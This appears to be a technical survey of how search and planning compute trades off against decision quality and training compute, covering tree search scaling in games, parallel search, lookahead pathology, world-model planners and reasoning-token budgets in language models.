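Some stopping rules ignore how much computing time they use and wait for a set level of confidence. Nameki and colleagues give such a rule for yes-or-no questions about a fixed tree, such as whether the driver can reach the station in 35 minutes on average. At each leaf whose average is on the "yes" side, the evidence is the number of samples times a measure of the distance between the average and the threshold. At a node where the planner chooses, the rule adds up the evidence from the branches, because a "yes" is wrong only if every promising branch is too slow. At a node where an opponent chooses, it takes the smallest value, because one bad branch is enough to make a "yes" wrong. The planner stops when the total at the root passes a limit that guarantees an error rate of at most $\delta$.

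Suppose trip times have a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The ring road has averaged 32 minutes over 50 trips and the bridge 34 minutes over 20. For normally distributed times, the evidence from a road is its number of trips times the squared distance of its average from 35, divided by twice the variance. This gives 50 × 9 / 72 = 6.25 for the ring road and 20 × 1 / 72 = 0.28 for the bridge, or about 6.5 in total. With $\delta$ at 5%, the total must reach a limit of about 29 before the planner stops. If the averages do not change, that takes nearly 240 ring road trips in total, even though the ring road's average is already 3.5 standard errors below 35 after 50. The limit is high partly because the planner checks after every simulation, and each check is another chance to stop because of a lucky streak.

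Under rules of this kind, the search runs longest when the averages are close to the threshold, or to each other if the aim is to find the best action. When delay is harmful, this is often a poor use of time, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal routes makes almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues add that many budgets are too small for any meaningful certificate. In such cases a method like halving, which aims for a good choice without proving that it is good, is more useful.

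### Sharing a clock between moves

In a game with a fixed total time, delay carries no direct penalty, but a second used on one move is unavailable for later moves. Time is divided best when the last second on each move adds the same value. Suppose a program has 20 seconds for two moves, both with the profile above, but a perfect decision is worth 1 on the first move and 0.1 on the second. Splitting the time equally gives a total value of 0.95. Using 15.8 seconds on the first move and 4.2 on the second gives 1.01.

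A game-playing program doesn't know in advance which moves will matter, so it typically sets an initial time budget with a simple rule, such as dividing the remaining time by the expected number of moves left, and adjusts that budget during the search. If it plays the most visited action, it can stop as soon as no other action can catch up. For example, if the leader has 5,200 visits, the runner-up has 3,000, and 2,000 simulations are left, the rest of the search can't change the move, so the program can save that time for later moves. The program can also extend the search when the most visited action isn't the one with the highest average. Sagers and colleagues mention such flexible time management as one reason to want an anytime form of halving, since a planner that may shorten or extend its search has no fixed budget to divide into phases.

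### Planning while the world moves

Only the clock changes while a chess player thinks, but in other planning problems the state can change during the search, so the root of the tree may be out of date when the search ends. For example, a car keeps moving while its planner runs, and an intruder can compromise another machine while a defender is still simulating responses to the first alarm.

A simple model shows how this limits the useful search time. Suppose the chosen action is worthless if the state has changed during the search, and changes arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second. The expected value of the action is $(1 - e^{-t/5})\,e^{-\lambda t}$, which is highest at

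$$t = 5 \ln\frac{0.2 + \lambda}{\lambda}.$$

With one change a minute on average, the best search lasts 12.8 seconds and the expected value is 0.75. With one change every ten seconds, the best search lasts 5.5 seconds and the expected value drops to 0.38. At that rate, a planner that always searched for 30 seconds would get 0.05.

The planner can avoid much of this loss by searching before a decision is due. If the car will reach the next junction in 30 seconds, the planner can predict its state there and use the 30 seconds to choose the turn without adding delay. Chess programs similarly search during the opponent's turn. But the planner must prepare for several possible states. If an action has four equally likely outcomes, 10,000 simulations of that action leave about 2,500 for the outcome that occurs, and with 100 equally likely outcomes they leave about 100.

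A planner can reuse the matching part of its old tree in the next search, but how much it can reuse depends on how it spent its budget. UCT puts most of a long search into the action it finally takes. In the example with 240 simulations, sequential halving gives the winner only 70, or 29%, so less of the search carries over to the next decision. With either method, the planner has to discard its tree and begin again from the new state when something unexpected happens, but an anytime algorithm has a first answer soon after it restarts.

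## Measured gains from more search time

Theorems can bound a planner's performance profile, but researchers have to measure its actual shape in experiments. Most of the data comes from games, because wins are easy to count.

### Go programs with and without a tree

In *Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go* (2006), Yoshimoto, Yoshizoe and colleagues tested one of the simplest possible planners, a program that played Go on a 9 × 9 board without building a search tree. It played random games to the end from the current position, averaged the final scores for each first move, and chose the move with the highest average. Each version played 200 games against a copy that used four times as many random games, from 10,000 against 40,000 up to 640,000 against 2,560,000. The advantage of the larger sample shrank with each increase in scale.

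The gains ran out sooner with two improvements. The first played a capturing move half the time in the otherwise random games, and the second stopped sampling moves that were already clearly worse. With both, the copy with four times the samples won only about 55% of its games, a gain of 35 Elo points, or about 17 per doubling. The margin of error over 200 games is about seven percentage points, so this result is consistent with no gain.

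Part of the planner's error comes from chance, and that part halves whenever the number of random games quadruples. The rest arises because the average result of random play differs from the result of good play. Improving the random games reduces this second part, but adding more of them doesn't. The program that favoured captures kept beating the basic one by about the same margin however large the samples were.

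A tree reduces that second error because the planner plays the first few moves well and only the later ones at random. *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010) reports games between the Go program MoGo and copies of itself with twice the simulations. Here are the copies' winning rates and the equivalent Elo gains.

| Simulations of the weaker copy | 9 × 9 board | 19 × 19 board |
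|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% (156 Elo) | 90.5% (392 Elo) |
| 4,000 | 68.7% (137 Elo) | 84.5% (295 Elo) |
| 16,000 | 66.5% (119 Elo) | 80.2% (243 Elo) |
| 256,000 | 61.0% (78 Elo) | 58.5% (60 Elo) |

The gains are far larger than in 2006, but they still decline as the budget grows, and on the full-size board they drop sharply between 16,000 and 256,000 simulations. Gains also declined at smaller budgets in Havannah, a board game in which players connect edges and corners. With slow, careful simulations, a player using 100 beat one using 50 in 63% of games, while a player using 10,000 beat one using 5,000 in only 52%, with a margin of 1.6 points.

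### Chess and the constant gain per doubling

In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) trained a small chess network of 3.45 million parameters on about 394 million positions scored by the Stockfish engine, then kept the network fixed and varied only the tree search. Its opponents were three versions of Stockfish set to different strengths. Without search, the network's preferred move earned a rating of 2448. With 800 simulations the rating was 2734, and four further doublings raised it to 2780, 2839, 2903 and 2967. The last setting used 12,800 simulations and about 14 seconds per move.

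The gain averages 58 Elo per doubling of simulations, and Alsakka reports a steady gain of about 55 with no sign of a ceiling. But each rating has a margin of error between 76 and 115 points, which is larger than the gain at any single step. If the errors are independent, the total gain from 800 to 12,800 simulations could be anywhere from about 95 to 370 Elo. The data therefore support a rise but can't show whether the gain per doubling stays constant.

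*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) covers a wider range. Braun's network trained on games against itself for two and a half days on eight GPUs. It then played 100 games against each of several versions of Stockfish, playing 50 openings from both sides.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Elo per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
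| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

The margins here are about 50 points. Between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations, Braun's figure almost equals Alsakka's, but over the whole range the gain per doubling clearly falls. Some of the fall in the last two rows comes from running 4 and then 16 simulations at once, which lowers the quality of each simulation.

A roughly constant gain per doubling is what one would expect from the shape of a tree. If each extra level multiplies the number of positions by $b$, doubling the simulations deepens the search by $\log 2 / \log b$ levels, or half a level when $b = 4$. If every extra level adds about the same strength, the rating after $N$ simulations is

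$$R(N) = R(1) + k \log_2 N .$$

This is a rule of thumb, since nothing guarantees that the tenth level adds as much as the fifth. When it holds with $k = 55$, each doubling of search time multiplies the odds of winning by $10^{55/400}$, or 1.37. The gain from each extra second shrinks quickly, from 55 Elo when added to a one-second search to 1.3 Elo when added to a one-minute search.

The average gain comes from a minority of decisions. In 72% of positions, Braun's program chose the same move with 600 simulations as with 10,000. Further search helped most when a few moves were closely matched. It helped little when the position was already decided or when the simulations were spread thinly over many moves.

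### Where the curves flatten

No player can do better than perfect play, so a program that is already close to it has little to gain from more search time. Some ratings measure this distance directly, such as those for the board game Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). In chess, a growing share of draws is a sign that play is nearing perfection. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) had AlphaZero play itself under standard chess rules and several variants. For each set of rules, it played 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. The share of draws was higher at one minute per move under every set of rules.

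Draws also shrink the rating gap between two programs. If the stronger one wins 70% of decisive games, it leads by 147 Elo when no games are drawn. When 90% of games are drawn, it scores only 52% overall and leads by 14 Elo.

This compression makes AlphaZero's curve harder to read. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, plots its rating against thinking time beside the ratings of Stockfish and of Elmo, a shogi engine. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than either, although it examined 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Until then, many people had believed that exhaustive search was naturally better suited to these games. Alsakka found a similar difference with his own network. Exhaustive search stopped improving at a depth of about six or seven levels, near a rating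 of 2550, while tree search kept gaining. His explanation is that an exhaustive search can pass a single bad evaluation up to the root, whereas tree search averages over many.

The other common limit is the evaluator. The error bound in the corrected convergence theorem contains a term that depends on the evaluator and doesn't shrink with more simulations at a fixed depth. A test of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, may show this limit. In a post on the project's forum, *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling*, Cscuile (2018) reported that each doubling above 400,000 nodes per move added only 1 to 7 Elo.

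Replies to the post questioned that conclusion. The test used one opponent, 12 openings and one computer, and the opponent may have been short of memory at long time limits. One user found that a newer release of the program switched its chosen move much more often late in the search, which suggests a flaw in the software. AlphaZero could examine 4.8 million positions in a minute, and forum members read its published curve as still rising near that level. But Cscuile noted that an older and smaller Leela network gained more from long searches than the newer one, which fits the idea that search adds less when the evaluator is better. The test is best treated as a measurement of one version of one program.

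Planners that use no trained network can stop improving at a very low win rate. In *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus*, Nelson ran a standard UCT planner on 62 simple arcade-style games, each with five levels. He repeatedly doubled the budget from 1 to 1,024 simulations per move and played each game 25 or 50 times at every setting. The competition that the games came from allows 40 milliseconds per move, enough for about 30 simulations. At that budget the planner won about 22% of games. The rate reached 26% at 256 simulations and stayed there through 1,024.

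Only about a dozen games showed a real difference between small and large budgets. In more than half of the games, the planner rarely won at any budget. In one game about crossing a road junction, it won every time with four simulations. *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?*, Nelson's web version of the study, offers two possible causes for the plateau. Each simulation stopped after ten moves, so the planner couldn't find a plan that needed more moves. And in games with random events, this type of planner may estimate the value of its moves poorly.

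At large budgets, though, the planner lost mostly by running out of time instead of dying early, and only 22% of games ended in an outright loss before the time limit. More search therefore greatly improved survival but barely changed the number of wins, so whether the curve looks flat depends on which of the two is scored.

### Why matches between copies exaggerate

Most of these gains were measured by having a program play a copy of itself, which inflates them. Both copies have the same evaluator and blind spots, so the copy with more time finds what the other finds and a little more. A different opponent exploits the blind spots, which extra search may not remove. Bourki and colleagues call it widely known that improvements are much smaller against humans or other types of program. They cite another Go program based on tree search whose results against GNU Go, a conventional program, levelled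 off as it ran more simulations.

Alsakka's program with 3,200 simulations was 260 Elo ahead of the version with 800 when the two played each other, but the same versions were only 105 Elo apart when tested against Stockfish opponents. The second figure has a wide margin of error, but the smaller gap is consistent with what Bourki and colleagues describe.

Direct matches are still the better way to find out which of two planners is stronger. Alsakka also tested a planner that starts with all moves and narrows them down in stages. Against the Stockfish opponents, it seemed about as strong as ordinary tree search and 4.8 times as fast. Thousands of direct games between the two showed it was about 200 Elo weaker with equal simulations and no better with equal time. The ratings from the Stockfish games had been too imprecise to reveal the difference.

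### More processors are not more seconds

Doubling the number of processors can double the number of simulations run in the same time, but the result usually differs from that of searching for twice as long. Each simulation should use the results of all the earlier ones, and with 16 processors, 15 results are typically still unavailable when a processor chooses its next path. If all 16 used the same averages, they would all choose the same path. Programs therefore treat a simulation in progress as a temporary loss, or add it to the visit count, which pushes the other processors towards different moves, including some that a sequential search would have ruled out.

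Braun measured how much a program's rating falls when it evaluates several new positions at once. With 1,000 simulations per move, running 4 at a time lowered the rating by 19 points and cut the time about fivefold. Running 16 at a time lowered it by 45 points and cut the time about elevenfold. Both losses are within the margin of error. With only 100 simulations per move, running 16 at a time lowered the rating by about 235 points. The search can then update on its results only six or seven times, compared with more than 60 at the larger budget. Evaluating several positions at once is still worthwhile for a planner with a deadline and a large budget. At 57 Elo per doubling, an elevenfold increase in simulations would add nearly 200 points, compared with a loss of 45.

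Liu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, put the cost in terms of regret. For a tree two levels deep, they proved that a planner which counts its unfinished simulations has a cumulative regret of order

$$\ln n + \frac{M}{\sqrt{\ln n}}$$

after $n$ simulations with $M$ processors. The first term is the regret of an ordinary sequential search, and the second is the price of working in parallel. That price grows in proportion to the number of processors and vanishes in the limit, but very slowly. Going from a thousand simulations to a million cuts it by only 29%.

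Steinmetz and Gini's *More Trees or Larger Trees* compared three ways to use eight times the computing power. Fuego, an open-source Go program, played 1,000 games in each condition against another program, Pachi, which always had 15 seconds per move on one processor. Fuego either searched for eight times as long, ran eight threads that shared one tree, or built separate trees on eight machines and chose the move by a vote at the end.

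| Fuego's resources | Wins on 9 × 9 | Wins on 19 × 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds, one thread | 53.2% | 42.1% |
| 120 seconds, one thread | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| 15 seconds, eight threads | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| 15 seconds, eight machines | 62.8% | 62.3% |

Adding threads worked better than searching longer, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The margins are about three points, too large to be chance on the large board. Steinmetz and Gini extended the search to 480 seconds, but extra time stopped helping at 120 seconds on the small board and 60 on the large one. They suspect that the tree had filled the available memory, forcing the program to discard parts of it. But eight threads should build a tree of about the same size in 15 seconds as one thread does in 120, so memory alone doesn't explain why adding threads kept helping. On this evidence, a planner's designers can't assume that gains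 from more seconds predict gains from more processors, or vice versa.

Separate trees were the weakest option on the small board. Voting cancels random errors in individual trees, but it cannot correct misjudgements that all the trees share, and each tree is only as deep as one processor can make it. Votes also split when there are few machines and several reasonable moves. Adding machines beyond 32 brought little or no gain on either board. Bourki and colleagues found that sharing results during the search helps. When 40 machines averaged their statistics for the top of the tree about three times a second, they won 94% of their 19 × 19 games against a version in which the machines voted only at the end.

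Planning a robot's movements is easier to run in parallel, because checking one short movement for collisions doesn't depend on checking another. *PATACON* (Oh, An and colleagues, 2026) plans motions under constraints, such as two arms that must keep hold of the same object. It proposes several consecutive short movements in a direction that the constraint allows, checks them all at once on a GPU, and keeps those before the first failure. In eight test problems, with robots of 7 to 35 joints, it was up to 11.25 times as fast as an earlier GPU planner. The earlier planner was faster on the problems with few joints, where managing the allowed directions takes more time than it saves. Both planners use a GPU, so the gain came from better proposals rather than more processors. Both also stop at the first valid path, so the speed-up lets the robot get an answer sooner or replan more often, but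 doesn't shorten its path.

### When deeper search chooses worse moves

More search can also make decisions worse, as Bourki and colleagues found in some simple Go positions. Two groups of stones are in a race to capture each other, and Black has already won it, so Black should play elsewhere. The Go program MoGo did so in every run with 1,000 simulations, but in only 58% of runs with 30,000, and otherwise wasted a move on the race. The random games apparently misplay the race, and more of them strengthen the planner's wrong conclusion. One attempted repair used a special solver for such races and discarded any simulation that contradicted the solver's result. That version chose well 93% of the time with 1,000 simulations and never with 30,000.

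Nau (1980) had already proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that deeper search makes the choice of move more and more random on infinitely many game trees. This effect is called lookahead pathology. The proof concerns minimax search, which evaluates positions a fixed number of levels ahead and assumes that each player picks the move with the best evaluation for that player.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every position offers two moves, and the final results are random, in proportions that make 62% of positions at each level wins for the player to move. The evaluator misjudges 10% of positions at every depth. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, so misjudging either one makes a lost position look won. One error is also usually enough to make a won position look lost.

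| Levels searched | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 19% |

The search collects errors faster than it corrects them, because the evaluator is no better four moves ahead than it is at the root.

Real games differ from this model in ways that usually help. Wins turn up at every depth, as when a chess game ends early in checkmate, and a deeper search finds more of these certain results. Abramson tested this in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* by running the same program with two evaluators, one that recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree and one that recognized them at various levels. Only the first produced the pathology.

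Neighbouring positions in real games also tend to have similar values, since one ordinary move seldom changes who is winning. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) combined the competing explanations for lookahead pathology into three factors. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), the 2010 paper found the pathology strongest when each position has many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluator can return only a few distinct scores. It was rare in real games, but it appeared in parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah. The 2022 paper also showed that it occurs with UCT in a family of artificial games.

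Searching deeper can also worsen decisions when a planner has no opponent. *Thinking Too Much*, a paper on pathfinding, argues that this pathology is a practical problem in that setting, not just a theoretical one. Earlier studies it cites reached conflicting conclusions about the remedy. One found that estimates that never exceed the true remaining distance prevent the effect, and another found that overestimates prevent it in the Eight Puzzle.

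### Planning inside a learned model

The planners described so far had an exact simulator, such as the rules of Go. A robot that works from camera images may have only a world model, a network trained to predict what each action will lead to. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, measured how much search such planners need. A typical one samples 300 sequences of actions, scores each with the world model, keeps the best ones, and samples the next 300 near them. After 30 rounds it has scored 9,000 sequences and takes the action it now rates best.

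Li and colleagues tested smaller search budgets on the same starting positions and goals as the full budget. They accepted a smaller budget once the data made it probable enough that its success rate was within a set tolerance of the full budget's. Their results include three world models, LeWM, Fast-LeWM and INTACT.

| Model and task | Success with full budget | Accepted budget (share of full) | Success with accepted budget |
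|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, reaching with an arm | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| LeWM, moving a cube | 71% | 13.3% | 74% |
| Fast-LeWM, pushing a block | 95% | 26.7% | 89% |
| INTACT, pushing a block | 95% | 26.7% | 94% |
| INTACT, reaching with an arm | 85% | 3.3% | 100% |

The necessary budget varied by a factor of 24 between models and tasks, so no single setting suits them all. INTACT needed only one round in some tasks because it also has a network trained to propose actions directly. The smaller searches often chose different actions from the full search but still succeeded, so Li and colleagues judge a budget by the outcome of the task rather than by whether the action matches that of a longer search.

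In the last row, thirty times as much search lowered the success rate from 100% to 85%. A likely cause, as in MoGo's capturing race, is that a planner that scores more sequences is more likely to find one that the model overrates. This can't happen with an exact simulator, though errors in the leaf evaluator can have a similar effect. The acceptance test checks only the average over a set of practice episodes, so a robot in an unfamiliar situation may need more search than those episodes did.

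These planners reprocessed the same camera image and goal in every round, although neither changed during a search. Processing them once made a 30-round search up to 2.45 times as fast without changing any result.

### Language models with more thinking tokens

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) acts as a search budget. But these models have no simulator to check their steps against and don't average over many possible futures, so the convergence theorems for tree search don't apply to them.

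A program can directly control how long a model reasons. When the model is about to stop, the program replaces the end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait", which usually makes the model continue and sometimes correct itself. This can raise accuracy while the model still has mistakes to find, but accuracy stops improving once the model only repeats itself.

Accuracy can also fall. Suppose a person has an apple and an orange, there is a 61% chance that the apple is of a certain variety, and the question is how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but a model that has to keep working may use the irrelevant number. This would resemble lookahead pathology, since a longer process has more chances to pick up an error and no external check to correct it.

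The model can instead use the same number of tokens to make several separate attempts and take a majority vote. Voting works only when the model is right more than half the time, or at least when its wrong answers disagree with one another. If three independent attempts are each right 60% of the time and the wrong answers always agree, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each attempt is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

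## How much training substitutes for how much search

Training improves a search like AlphaZero's through the network's prior, the weight $P_a$ in the selection formula, and through its leaf evaluations. Improving either one improves the planner's first answer, but they differ in how they affect the gain from another second of search.

A good prior narrows the search tree. Suppose each position has 30 moves and the network puts almost all its weight on three of them. If simulations spread evenly over the moves searched, 10,000 simulations reach 2.7 levels deep with all 30 moves and 8.4 levels with three. Doubling the simulations adds 0.2 of a level in the wide tree and 0.63 in the narrow one, so extra search time adds about three times as much depth when the tree is narrow.

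A bad prior can make extra search time useless. Suppose a program uses AlphaZero's selection rule with $c_{\text{puct}} = 2$ and scores untried moves as 0, and its leading move averages 0.5. After $N$ simulations, an untried move with prior probability $P$ has a selection score of $2P\sqrt N$, so when $P$ is small the search first tries the move after roughly $(0.25/P)^2$ simulations. A prior of 0.1% delays the first try until about simulation 64,000, and a prior of 0.01% delays it until about 6.3 million. At 10,000 simulations a second, the second delay is more than ten minutes, and any shorter search misses the move even if it is the best one.

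A more accurate leaf evaluator is generally slower. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board each turn. With enough training, playing strength grew as the number of network parameters to the power 0.88 in one game and 0.87 in the other, or about 105 Elo for each doubling of the network. But every program used the same number of simulations per move, so the larger networks also used more compute per move.

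Under a deadline, a network twice as large runs about half as many simulations, so it is the better choice only where doubling the simulations would add less than the 105 Elo gained by doubling the network's size. In Braun's chess tests, doubling the simulations added more than 105 Elo below 1,000 simulations and less above that. These tests don't locate the crossover for Pentago, but they suggest that a small, fast network suits short searches and a large one suits long searches. The large network also needs enough training. *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Neumann and Gros, reports an exponent of only 0.35 for Connect Four, or 42 Elo per doubling of network size, in an earlier experiment with a fifth as many training steps.

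### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the most direct measurement of the tradeoff between training and search. It uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex has no draws, and on small boards a solver can play perfectly, so perfect play fixes the top of the rating scale at zero.

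Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models of various sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then measured their strength with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. With one node, the program plays straight from its network, without lookahead. For each model he fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve.

With a 64-node search tree, once the program began to improve, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo until it reached perfect play. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two games in three. Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times in three.

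He then found that with ten times more training compute, a player needs only about a fifteenth of the search compute to reach the same strength, until the search tree is down to one node. Gaining 500 Elo takes 10 times more training compute or about 15 times more search compute, so doubling training compute adds about 150 Elo and doubling search compute adds about 130.

A program rated −1,000 on the 9 × 9 board is a thousand points below perfect play. To reach that rating with 64 nodes per move, it needs about a hundredth of the training compute that perfect play requires. If we count that hundredth as 1 unit, the exchange rate gives the other combinations of training and search that reach the same rating.

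| Nodes searched per move | Training compute needed |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 1 |
| 8 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 1 | 34 |

Below the last row of the table, there is no search left to remove, so further training only raises the rating. The table assumes networks of equal size. Jones counts search in arithmetic operations, so if the better-trained network is also larger, it can search fewer nodes with the same compute.

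Which row is cheapest depends on how many decisions the program will make. Write $C$ for the training compute, $s$ for the search compute per decision and $n$ for the number of decisions. Along a line of constant strength, $s$ is proportional to $C^{-1.18}$, because $10^{1.18}$ is 15. The total $C + ns$ is smallest when

$$C = 1.18\,n\,s,$$

so the cheapest program uses about 54% of its lifetime compute on training and the rest on search, whatever the target rating. If it will make a hundred times as many decisions, it should get about 8 times the training and search about 12 times less for each decision. The rule fails once the tree has shrunk to one node, and it treats compute as equally expensive before and after deployment. With a deadline of a few seconds, that second assumption is usually wrong.

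### Why a little search replaces so much training

The trade-off between training and search compute surprised Jones at first, because a single decision takes far less compute than training. He explains that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare a network to play well in every position that might arise. Similarly, a driving planner can use all its time on the junction ahead under current conditions, whereas a trained policy has to cover every junction at every hour, and most of what it learned is irrelevant to the current turn.

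Training covers positions unevenly. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often each position occurred in games between AlphaZero programs. The counts followed Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common item appears about a hundredth as often as the most common. They also compared the networks' evaluations in Connect Four with an exact solver's. The networks were most accurate on the most common positions and became less accurate as positions became rarer.

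Common positions come early in the game and have a huge tree of continuations, so they take the solver longest. Rare positions tend to come late and need little search. Training and search therefore partly complement each other, since the network performs best where search takes the most compute. This may be one reason that adding a little search to a trained network helps so much. The 2024 paper doesn't test that directly, because its programs always searched 300 nodes per move.

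A larger network can play worse. In Checkers and in Oware, a board game of sowing and capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games converge on a fairly small set of endings, which therefore appear very often in the training data. The larger networks judged those endings better but the more important early positions worse. In such games, using more compute to train a bigger network can't replace search, at least without changing how the network trains.

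### Later tests of the rate

In 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, repeated and extended the Hex experiment. Its *Trading off compute in training and inference* models strength as the sum of two S-curves, one in training compute and one in the number of nodes searched. Ten times the training replaced about 40 times the search for weak programs, but only about 5 times for strong ones. Above a rating of about −500, a larger network alone stopped helping and the program needed more nodes. At perfect play the trade disappeared, and a single combination of training and search needed the least compute. Jones's factor of 15 lies between these values and is best read as a typical rate for the middle of the curve.

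*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports AlphaZero runs on board games in which more search improved play at every stage of training. The trade-off between training and search budgets was again a straight line on logarithmic scales.

The value of training compute varies more between games. In Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros found that strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55, against about 1.3 for Jones's Hex data. A tenfold increase in training compute adds 220 Elo under the smaller exponent and 520 under the larger. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ, but suggest either the games themselves or the fact that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider. How much training substitutes for search depends on the value of each, so a planner's designer would have to measure both on the problem at hand.

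An AlphaZero network learns from the searches that the program runs while playing itself. Neumann and Gros count about 2,000 network evaluations during this play for each one that updates the network. Most of the training compute therefore goes to search, done in advance on positions that may never come up again.

### Networks that play alone

The idea that training could substitute for search gained support in 2016, when the networks of DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go without lookahead about as well as programs that simulated thousands of random games. DeepMind (2017) then announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 when its network chose moves without search.

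A gap of 2,130 Elo points predicts that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Closing the gap would take about 18,000 times as much training at the Hex rate of 500 Elo per tenfold increase, or about five billion times as much at the rate for Connect Four and Pentago. Nobody has measured the rate for full-size Go over such a range, so the calculation mainly shows how widely reasonable guesses can differ.

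Poker programs allow a similar comparison. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. It computed a strategy for the whole game in advance, treating many similar situations as identical to save memory, and then searched during play for a more detailed strategy for the current hand. In 2018 Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos showed that a program using this kind of search could beat two earlier top programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Brown said in a 2024 talk that 20 seconds of search had improved a poker program as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. That figure is presumably an extrapolation, since a model that large would have been impossible to train.

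Chess has gone furthest in the other direction, replacing search with training. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network of 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million human games, with the Stockfish engine scoring the moves. The network looks at one position, estimates the value of each legal move and plays the best one. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though Lichess ratings aren't comparable with the chess ratings given earlier. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion moves, or 24 years of processor time, so the network learned from a great deal of search even though it does none when it plays. Neumann and Gros point out that the network solved more chess puzzles when it trained on every position equally often than when it saw common positions more often, which fits the evidence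 that training neglects rare positions.

### Language models

When a language model reasons for longer or makes several attempts at a question, the extra compute can also replace training.

Epoch AI's 2023 study, which predates models trained specifically to reason at length, expected that 10 to 100 times more compute per answer could usually replace about ten times the training. It expected far more where a program can check answers cheaply, as with computer code that must pass tests. There, 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training. The reason is that a checker makes every extra attempt useful. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

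$$1 - (1-p)^k .$$

A model that is right 1% of the time needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer, and one that is right 10% of the time needs 7. Without a checker, someone has to pick the correct answer out of the 69 attempts. Epoch AI had low confidence in its largest figures, which extrapolate well beyond the data. It also found that extra attempts eventually stopped helping on an easier set of mathematics problems.

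In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the estimate on models that reason at length. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations scored 70% with 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match it. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is almost exactly Jones's rate for Hex, probably by coincidence. The comparison pools models from several years, and newer ones benefit from better methods as well as more compute.

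He also found that scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens in every period he examined, and that models with more training scored higher at any number of tokens. Which model gains more from extra tokens can depend on the task. OpenAI released its gpt-oss model in two sizes at the same time. The larger gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller gained more on a test of customer-service tasks.

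How much search a given increase in training replaces also depends on the kind of training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve its reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more compute per answer takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, so a tenfold increase in this training replaces only about a threefold increase in search. OpenAI's next model, o3, is consistent with this estimate: it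 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score.

Ord cites Jones for the claim that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more search. But Jones's rate is 15 times more search for every 10 times more training, so 100 times more training is worth 15 × 15, or 225, times more search.

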